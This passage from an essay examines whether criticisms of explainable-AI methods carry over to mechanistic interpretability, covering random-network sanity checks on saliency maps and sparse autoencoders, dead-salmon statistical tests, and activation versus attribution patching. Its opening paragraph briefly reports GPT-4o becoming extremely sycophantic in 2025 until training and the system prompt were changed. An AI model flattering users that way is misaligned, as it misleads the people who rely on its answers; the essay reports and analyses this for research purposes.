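Potts does not mention the essay but addresses scepticism of the same kind. He observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study undeterred. He concedes, however, that as of August 2025 he still had no success story in safety to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part.

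Sharkey concedes even more on sparse autoencoders. A month after the essay appeared, he wrote that a new crisis had begun, and that DeepMind's negative results seemed to have been "the straw that broke the camel's back". But he draws the opposite lesson and wants to replace the method with a better mechanistic one, which would split up a network's weights instead of its activations. He admits that this alternative was not yet scalable or robust enough to be proven. Researchers can thus agree about most of the record and disagree about what to do next. None of these replies objects to including saliency maps in that record.

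### The opposite error

In his post, Sharkey presented mechanistic interpretability as, in spirit, a branch of computational neuroscience. A commenter asked why he had left out research on explainable AI, and suggested that the new name had served to distance Olah's work from methods with known weaknesses, while "mechanistic interpretability methods repeatedly fall prey to the exact same points of failure".

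The first half of this is true of Olah's choice of name, but his reasons for choosing it aren't evidence of whether the methods fail. The commenter's only example of a repeated failure is the disappointment with sparse autoencoders. "Exact same" is too strong for that example, because losing to a baseline at detecting harmful messages is a different failure from returning the same picture for a trained network and a random one.

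A milder version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. The BERT illusion arose because researchers read the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and found a pattern that seemed convincing. Labels on sparse autoencoder latents also come from the texts that activate them most strongly, so a label that nobody has checked on other text can fail for the same reason, even though the latent lies inside the network.

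Sharkey himself also gives some support to the commenter's charge that the field ignores outside work. Neuroscientists had known about neurons that respond to several unrelated things since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". Researchers on artificial networks did not emphasise the problem until about 2018, and the dictionary-learning method they eventually adopted in response had existed in neuroscience since the 1990s. Elsewhere in the discussion, Sharkey calls the boundary of his field "fairly arbitrary", so that boundary is not a reason to exempt a method from criticism.

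The commenter recommended a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor that engineers fully understand. One method was to disable parts and observe the effects, much like ablation in a neural network. The methods produced plausible results but failed to show how the processor works.Direct access to a system's internals, even with the ability to intervene on them, therefore does not guarantee a correct explanation.

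### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give a reason to hold both kinds of work to the same standard. An average reduces a long list of incomes to one number. In the same way, they argue, an explanation reduces a complicated function to a few numbers. They define a statistic of a function as a rule F of the form

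F(f, D, x) = (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

where f is the function, D a distribution of inputs, x a particular input and the s's the resulting numbers. F may ignore D or x. For a saliency map, f is the network's score for "dog", x is the photograph and each s belongs to one pixel. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM fit the definition too, and so does an ordinary error rate.

A statistic is useful only if people know what it means. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because they show what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important, but they fail the standard because different methods give very different scores for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

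One way to establish what a statistic means is to list the properties that any measure of a concept must have, then prove that only that statistic has them all. Lundberg and Lee took this approach with SHAP, but Bordt and colleagues still include SHAP among the methods whose meaning is unclear. A uniqueness proof helps only if users can tell which question the statistic is meant to answer.

When feature attributions have no clear interpretation, people supply their own. Bordt and colleagues compare this to the way scientists often mistake the p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true. Users may, for instance, take an attribution score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant to the prediction, or that a classifier is fair.

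The argument extends to mechanistic interpretability because researchers who train probes or sparse autoencoders are doing statistics on a dataset of activations. But the argument has to be adjusted so that the statistic depends on the network's weights and not only on f, because two networks can compute the same function with different activations. Bordt and colleagues make this adjustment for any explanation method that depends on how a network is parametrised.

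They also point out that a feature attribution method offers one fixed statistic for every model, while mechanistic researchers usually start with a particular network and look for a statistic that reveals something about it. But the same questions apply to whatever statistic the researchers choose: does it correspond to an intuitive concept, and what concrete questions can it answer?

The induction score does fairly well, because it is easy to say what a high value means. It does not show how much the head contributes to in-context learning, and a researcher who read it that way would make the same kind of mistake as a doctor who misreads a saliency map. The meaning of a latent labelled "refusal" is less clear, because someone has to establish separately that its direction relates to refusing. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability has good answers in some cases,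 such as a probe that predicts something interpretable.

Searching for a statistic that suits one network can also increase the risk of finding a pattern by chance. As in ordinary statistics, this risk arises when someone tries many probes, layers and datasets and reports the combination that looks most meaningful. Applying a fixed method to every model reduces it.

This argument is limited because the definition also covers error rates and fairness measures, which Bordt and colleagues consider perfectly usable, so falling under it is not a fault. Bordt and colleagues show that mechanistic researchers have to answer the same questions as everyone else. Each method has to be examined separately to find out whether its answers are as bad as those for feature attributions.

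### Four questions

Hendrycks and Hiscott count a failure of saliency maps against methods that may not share its cause. A defender who answers every criticism with "that was explainable AI" makes the opposite mistake and dismisses criticisms that do carry over. Four questions guard against both mistakes. They come from comparing the two mistakes, not from any of the works discussed above.

1. Does the mechanistic method use the criticised mathematics? A fault in a gradient does not disappear when the gradient concerns an attention head instead of a pixel.
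2. Does it make the criticised claim? A method that gives a true answer to a modest question can still mislead when people use it to support a bigger claim.
3. Does its evidence have the same gap? The BERT illusion could occur because researchers had looked at only one dataset, and the same gap can exist in work with no mathematics in common.
4. Does it serve the same user and purpose? An explanation that misleads a doctor might be quite adequate for a researcher choosing the next experiment.

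A criticism need not depend on all four questions. The first matters most for the criticism that gradients are unreliable, and the fourth for the criticism that explanations do not improve people's decisions. A "no" to one question blocks only the criticisms that need a "yes" to it. A method can also have faults that saliency maps lack. The work on Chinchilla, for example, took months, while a saliency map takes one backward pass.

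Attribution patching makes a short test case. It is a shortcut for activation patching, which takes a long time on a large model because every component needs its own run of the network. If patching would change an activation from a to a′, attribution patching estimates the resulting change in the output y from a gradient instead:

change in y ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

Gradients describe a function only in the immediate surroundings of one value, which is a well-known weakness. Suppose that y = a when a is between 0 and 1, and y = 1 for any larger a. Let a = 3 and a′ = 0. Activation patching replaces a with a′, and y falls from 1 to 0. But a tiny change in a at 3 has no effect on y, so the gradient is zero and the gradient-based estimate of the change is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, when the actual change is −1.

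This criticism of saliency maps can transfer to mechanistic interpretability, because the mathematics is the same whether the scores are for pixels or activations. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that doubts about the reliability of attribution methods remain when researchers apply them to internal representations. Whether the criticism applies depends on what researchers claim about the scores. It applies if they present the scores as the circuit itself, but using the scores to choose components for further testing involves a much weaker claim.

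Activation patching closes only part of the gap in the evidence. Researchers can run it on every high-scoring component and discard those that turn out not to matter, but they will probably never test a component that scored zero, like the one in the example. That component stays out of the circuit, and the results don't show that it is missing. The fourth question doesn't affect this criticism, because the omission is the same whoever reads the results, but it would rule out a complaint that the scores confuse bank customers, who never see them.

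The criticism therefore applies to attribution patching, though more to what the method leaves out than to what it finds. It does not apply to activation patching, which serves the same purpose but measures the change in output directly, without a gradient.

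## Do mechanistic methods fail the random-network test that some saliency maps failed?

The saliency map finding on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method draws almost the same map for both networks, the map can't be showing what the trained one has learned.

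Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders and probes. Some of the results resemble the saliency map failure, but the tests differ in what they randomise and what they compare.

### What the test found for saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and computed a saliency map for an image. They then replaced the weights of the output layer with random values and computed the map again. Next they randomised the layer below, and continued down towards the input until the whole network was random. In another version they randomised only one layer. At each step they compared the new map with the original by eye and with similarity measures such as rank correlation, which is high when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They also tested networks trained on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images,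 but the data contain no real relation between image and class for it to learn.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because they changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives a much cleaner picture that mostly shows outlines. Adebayo and colleagues compared this to an edge detector, a simple program that can draw the outline of a dog without any training. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values were harder to judge, since the image stays visible in the product even when the gradient is meaningless.

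Only some saliency maps failed the test. The oldest method, the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, passed. But passing is only weak evidence that a map is good, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still be noisy or easy to misread.

Later papers questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that the choice of task can distort the result. Suppose every image shows one object on a blank background. A method that correctly finds the influential pixels may mark the object for both a trained network and a random one, because the image contains nothing else to mark. The similarity would then come from the images, not from a fault in the method.

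Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further problems with the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. A map of pure noise does very well, since one sample of noise doesn't resemble another. Randomising from the top down also leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged, so a correct map should keep some of its old shape. Suppose the output is v₁a₁ + v₂a₂, with activations a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 0.1. Even after v₁ and v₂ are replaced with random numbers, the first unit still contributes more to the output unless v₁ is over 100 times smaller in magnitude than v₂.

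These objections make the test less useful for ranking methods, but they don't show that Guided Backpropagation is a good explanation of why a network chose one class over another. They also mean that anyone who runs the test on another method has to consider what a random network still has in common with a trained one, which is quite a lot for language models.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random language models

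Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream, the list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens.

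| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained** | Learned | Learned |
| **Step-0** | The random values from before training | Random, but fixed for each token |
| **Re-randomised, with embeddings** | Random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix | Random, but fixed for each token |
| **Re-randomised, without embeddings** | Random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix | Learned |
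| **Control** | Learned | New random noise each time a token appears |

The control is a trained model given meaningless input, to show what the scores look like when a latent has nothing consistent to respond to.

The main measure was an auto-interpretability score. For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random, and a language model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each one. The model was then shown texts with certain tokens marked and had to judge, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were ones that activated the latent. The score can be read as the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

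On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the random versions overlapped at every layer examined, while the control stayed close to chance. The autoencoder also reconstructed activations with broadly similar accuracy for trained and random models. On the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

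The results also depended on the choice of random network. The re-randomised versions, whose weights have the same typical size as the trained ones, resembled the trained model more closely than the Step-0 version did. Using only the Step-0 model as a baseline would have shown a larger difference between trained and random networks, and some of that difference might have come from the size of the weights rather than from anything they encode.

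This looks like what happened to Guided Backpropagation, but Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps themselves, whereas Heap and colleagues compared the scores that explanations received. The difference matters because two autoencoders can get the same average score with different latents.

Heap and colleagues checked whether the latents were in fact different. They had expected those from random models to be simple, so they measured how widely each latent spreads its activity over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, counted over the texts that activate it most strongly. The measure is the entropy

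H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent active only on the token "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise this way, and latents remained tied to one token or a few.

So the latents do change when the weights are random, but the usual score doesn't reflect the change. A latent for "bank" is easy to describe and easy to predict from its description, so it scores highly even though the network has only passed the word along. Entropy, however, is only a rough substitute for a better measure. The control had high entropy throughout because its input was random, which made its latents active on many unrelated tokens. High entropy can therefore mean that a latent is abstract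 or that it is meaningless.

### Why random networks give readable latents

A network with random weights computes nothing useful, but it doesn't destroy its input. Suppose that a token's embedding x is a sum of a few feature directions. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D and their strengths are the list z, then x = Dz. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The result is again a sum of a few directions with the same strengths, but the directions are different. A sparse autoencoder is designed to find this kind of structure, so it can find the original features after a random layer as well as before it.

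Real networks also apply non-linear functions, for which the equation does not hold exactly. Heap and colleagues therefore ran small experiments in which they passed artificial data through random two-layer networks and trained autoencoders on the output. The output from structureless noise was almost as easy to describe with a few active latents as the output from structured data. A random network may therefore preserve structure that is already in the text, or it may add some of its own. Heap and colleagues found some support for both and left open which matters more in a language model.

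The control suggests that the input at least partly explains the scores. The control had learned weights but still scored close to guessing, while the random models, which had a fixed embedding for each token, scored well. A consistent link between a word and a list of numbers seems to be enough for a good auto-interpretability score, even if the rest of the network has learned nothing.

One could reply that the single-token latents an autoencoder finds in a random network are accurate, since a random network passes tokens along. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They also say they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like a verdict on the method. The current title refers to the metrics, which describes the result better.

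### Measures that do separate trained from random

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with more kinds of measures in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on one layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using both the trained model and its Step-0 version. Several of their measures use texts that people have already sorted by topic, profession or sentiment. These measures can show whether a latent matches a concept someone chose in advance, whereas an auto-interpretability score can be high whatever concept the latent matches.

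In sparse probing, researchers look for the latents that best separate, for example, positive reviews from negative ones, and train a small classifier on those latents alone. Another measure tests whether an autoencoder represents two concepts separately. Researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to predict profession from gender. They then delete the latents most related to gender and test the classifier on biographies without this bias. If accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data would reach 95%, the score is (75 − 65)/(95 − 65), or one third.

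The autoencoders from the trained model did much better on both measures. The auto-interpretability score again favoured the trained model only slightly. The scoring task differed slightly from Heap and colleagues' main measure, because the judge had to pick out whole passages that activate the latent instead of checking marked tokens.

The random model scored better on one of the measures, which tests whether deleting the latents for one category, such as dentists, harms the detection of dentists but not of accountants. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the measure records changes in accuracy within one model, and the random model starts from a much lower accuracy.

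The same caution applies to the results that favour the trained model. Probes that read the residual stream directly, with no autoencoder, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random network thus keeps most of the information needed for these tasks, but the trained one has an advantage before anyone trains an autoencoder, which must explain some of the difference between the two sets of autoencoders. The benchmark was designed to compare autoencoders on the same model, which avoids this problem. Still, on the random model the autoencoders did about as well as a direct reading of the residual stream, or worse, so they don't produce good results regardless of the model.

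Heap and colleagues also report two older results that show a difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This fits the Pythia results, where the scores distinguished trained from random models best at the smallest sizes. In the other study, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones.

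Heap and colleagues suggest a reason why chess differs from language. The rarity of a word such as "serendipitous" is closely connected with its meaning, so a method that looks for rarely active features will find meaningful ones in the text itself. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare in this way. Researchers in the chess study could also read the true position from the board, so they could check whether a latent matched a fact about the game without needing a language model to judge whether it had a sensible description.

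### Freezing the autoencoder instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged, to test whether training the autoencoder contributes much to its scores. The experiment gives little evidence about whether the scores depend on what the language model learned, because every latent in it comes from a trained language model.

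The experiment had three handicapped versions:

- In the Frozen Decoder version, the directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each of them.
- In the Frozen Encoder version, the pattern to which each latent responds is random and never changes. The autoencoder still learns the thresholds for activation and the directions.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, the directions start at random values and may move a limited distance.

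In the main results, these versions nearly match normal autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact but leave others intact, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates the city with French.

No single handicapped version achieved all of these results. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing. The averages below are for one popular autoencoder design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

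| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully trained** | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| **Frozen Decoder** | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| **Soft-Frozen Decoder** | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| **Frozen Encoder** | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder does well at probing and badly at editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues also trained each version three times, at two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, and tested the differences for statistical significance. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. In the rest, three runs are too few to show that the versions are equally good. It is therefore too strong to say that the frozen versions "match" full training, though the differences are often uncomfortably small.

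At two of the three layers, the editing score could hardly have separated good autoencoders from bad ones. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. An edit that changed nothing would fail completely on the first part and succeed completely on the second, so it would score about 0.5. Every version at those two layers scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained one. One frozen autoencoder on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, yet scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for full training. At layer 12 of Gemma, where the score is more informative, the Frozen Decoder did much worse than the fully trained version.

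That leaves the Soft-Frozen Decoder as the strongest evidence, but its strength depends on how random the decoder really is. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying that close to any of the 73,728 starting points is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, so the latents should almost never line up with a real feature.

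They can, however, line up partially. Let r be the random starting direction and u a real feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the real feature. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent can therefore obey the rule and still learn a great deal about a feature. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the learned part can be at most about 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, which is a surprisingly small loss. This stricter version supports the argument better than the one in the headline.

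The encoder affects interpretability scores more than the decoder does, because a label describes when a latent is active and the encoder determines that. A Frozen Decoder or Soft-Frozen Decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so it is not very surprising that people or language models can describe its latents. The Frozen Encoder, whose encoder is not trained, is the harder test. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Some still had descriptions as sensible as those from normal training, and a researcher who saw only the best examples might not have noticed anything wrong.

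### A test with known answers

Nobody knows a language model's true features, if it has any, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct number to use at a time, which a researcher studying a real model wouldn't know. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

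When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

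This is stronger evidence against the method than the frozen versions provide, because it measures the latents directly instead of relying on a score. An autoencoder can reproduce activations well even when its directions are wrong. However, the data were artificial, and their features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. TopK's large advantage also shows that the failure depends on the autoencoder's design. On real activations that advantage disappeared, and frozen versions of TopK came as close to full training as frozen versions of the others did. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

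They also suggest why sparse probing is easy to score well on. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance, so picking the best one afterwards makes the autoencoder look better than it is. Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem with an fMRI scan of a dead salmon, which appeared to show brain activity when they didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

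### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time flagged spots in the scan as responding to the task, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested. If researchers test 10,000 spots, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about 500 false alarms even when there is no brain activity. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each spot must then pass a threshold of 0.0005%, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.05.

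*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to name a failure in which a method finds an explanation in a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Its opening example is a BERT model with random weights. A search through the model's activations for patterns that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews finds several that look significant. The usual statistical corrections should remove most of them.

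In other cases, correcting for multiple tests is not enough. A probe on a random network can be far more accurate than guessing, and no correction will remove that difference, because the random network does contain information about the review, which it received from the words. Comparing the probe with guessing is therefore a mistake when the claim is about what the network learned in training.

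The paper therefore proposes a test in which random networks provide the standard of comparison. A researcher computes some score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. They then make B copies of the network with random weights, repeat the entire analysis on each, and count how many copies score at least as high as T. Call this count k. The p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained network is 81% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on 20 random networks score between 70% and 83%, and two score at least 81%. Then p = (1 + 2)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.14, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The probe does much better than guessing, but the result gives no good reason to credit training for its accuracy. If none of the 20 had reached 81%, p would have been 1/21 ≈ 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 random networks.

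Researchers still need to correct for multiple tests, as the dead salmon study showed. If they test all 12 layers of the standard version of BERT and apply the Bonferroni correction, a layer's result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. Reaching that threshold requires at least 239 random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes on BERT, comparing them with probes on 100 random copies of the network. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews clearly beat guessing on every layer of the trained model. None was significantly better than the probes on random networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. The paper adds that the other layers do contain this information, but much of it is available from the token embeddings alone, and a random network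 passes it on.

Researchers can compare a trained network with a fully randomised copy, but they can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each comparison tests something different. Comparison with the re-randomised Pythia models that keep the learned embeddings, for instance, tests whether the later layers add anything to those embeddings.

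The result also depends on which score the test uses. For the largest Pythia model, the test would probably find no significant difference in average auto-interpretability scores between the trained network and random ones. The same autoencoders might well pass if the score were entropy in the later layers. A failure therefore shows that one measure cannot distinguish the trained network from random ones, though another measure might.

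### Scores, methods and claims

The average auto-interpretability score does worst in these experiments. It measures how well a description predicts when a latent is active, but a high score does not show that the network learned the concept described, since random networks with many layers can get similar scores. High explained variance does not show this either, because autoencoders can explain 71% of the variance while recovering fewer than a tenth of the right features. Anyone who cites either number as proof that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses is repeating the mistake people made with Guided Backpropagation, which was to treat a convincing result as a sign of what the network learned without checking whether training affected that result.

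The case against sparse autoencoders as a method is weaker. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same image for different networks, whereas autoencoders find different latents in trained and random networks, and measures based on known concepts mostly detect the difference. The tests on artificial data do show a fault in the method: three of the four designs missed over 90% of the features under conditions that should have favoured them. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real models, but it is reason enough not to assume that a set of latents is complete or that it includes the rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

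For an individual latent, what the random-network result means depends on what the researcher claims. A latent can be active on the word "bank" even in a random network, and a high score supports the claim that it is. But the claim that the model has learned to distinguish river banks from financial banks is about training. To support it, a researcher could check whether any latents in random copies of the network separate the two meanings equally well. They would need to search all the latents in each copy, as they did in the trained model, or the comparison would favour the trained model.

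Other mechanistic methods need their own tests, and some random networks pass even causal tests when the search for an explanation is flexible enough. The induction score should do well on the random-network test, because a head with random weights should not particularly favor the token that an induction head would copy. If the head spread its attention evenly over 100 earlier tokens, it would score about 0.01, far below a head that reliably attends to the right one. Comparing trained and random networks this way could show that training produced the attention pattern, but not that the model relies on the head to copy text.

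## Does intervening on a network answer the charge that explanations are unfaithful?

The charge of unfaithfulness is that an explanation can seem right without matching what the model computes. For example, a saliency map that highlights a dog's head seems to explain the label "dog" because a person would look there too, but the model might have given the same label without the head. Attention weights have drawn a similar objection. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that mechanistic researchers still present attention patterns as if they were saliency maps, though they more often support them with causal evidence.

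Mechanistic interpretability researchers answer the charge of unfaithfulness with causal evidence from interventions. If a component does what a researcher thinks it does, changing it should change the output in a predictable way, and the researcher can test this. A wrong prediction counts against the explanation, however plausible it sounded.

Intervening on a network answers the charge of unfaithfulness for a narrow claim, that changing a given component in a given way, on given inputs, changes the output by a given amount. The charge still applies when researchers estimate the change instead of measuring it. It also applies when they conclude from the measurement that they have found everything that matters, or that the model normally works through the component they changed.

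### Activation patching, step by step

In a well-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

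Activation patching tests whether a particular head matters for this:

1. Run the model on a reference sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, and store the head's activation.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace the head's activation with the stored one. The later layers then compute their results from the replacement.
3. Compare the logit difference with its original value. A large drop means that the head carried information about the names.

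The choice of reference sentence determines what the test detects. A head that only tracks grammar has much the same activation in both sentences, so replacing that activation changes little.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement called path patching, in which the replacement affects only a chosen part of the network. They began with the direct route from each head to the output and found three late-layer heads whose replacement greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attended mainly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads Name Mover Heads.

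Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". By patching the routes into these heads, they identified four heads in earlier layers that influence where the Name Mover Heads attend. When they replaced the signals from those four, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John". The four heads rely on others that detect a repeated name. Some of these are induction heads, but here their output indicates where the repeated name first appeared rather than predicting the next token.

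In the resulting simple account, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. Circuit researchers call this property "faithfulness", but it shows only that the circuit can do most of the task. The model may also do the task in another way, so the circuit may not fully match what the model computes.

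The account also leaves out the MLPs, the layers that sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs when they looked for the circuit, but the model could no longer do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first.

Wang and colleagues tested a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" too should produce more errors. They added a sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. The examples are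 still good evidence, because the account could easily have failed on sentences that weren't used to build it.

### When a gradient replaces the intervention

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLPs, and a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, which takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass for all the components.

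Feature attribution has long used the same calculation as attribution patching. One standard method multiplies the gradient for each input token by the difference between that token's embedding and a baseline. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls the version of attribution patching that scores connections "essentially identical" to this method. Researchers can therefore describe a circuit as causal even though they found it using scores calculated in the same way as a saliency map.

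The estimate fails where the output has levelled off, because the gradient there is zero. This also happens in a function with two causes. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

When a and b are zero or more, y equals their sum, capped at 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, attribution patching estimates that setting a to 0 would leave y unchanged, so it gives a score of zero to the only cause of the output. Setting a to 0 actually lowers y from 1 to 0.

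Until recently, it was unclear how large such errors are in practice. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In the indirect-object task, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

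Most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. A component can respond almost linearly while the response of later layers to it curves sharply. Zhang and Wang found almost no relation between the curvature at a neuron and the curvature of the whole network's response, so inspecting a component alone doesn't show whether its score is reliable.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recommend using attribution patching only to choose which components to test by activation patching. They concentrated on important components with low attribution scores, because this procedure would leave those untested.

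### Four repairs, two of them from explainable AI

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses a component. One is saturation, as in the ReLU example. If an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change to its input barely moves that attention, but a large change may redirect it completely. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

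The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. A component may raise the output directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, so that the two effects no longer cancel in every estimate, and average the absolute values of the results. Their combined method, AtP*, missed fewer important components in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters.

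Hanna and colleagues took their fix, integrated gradients, from explainable AI, where Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for scoring inputs. The method averages the gradient at several points between the two values. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 at a = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0 at a = 1.2 and 1.5. The average over these five evenly spaced points is 0.6, so the estimate is −1.5 × 0.6 = −0.9. Using more points brings the estimate closer to the true value of −1.

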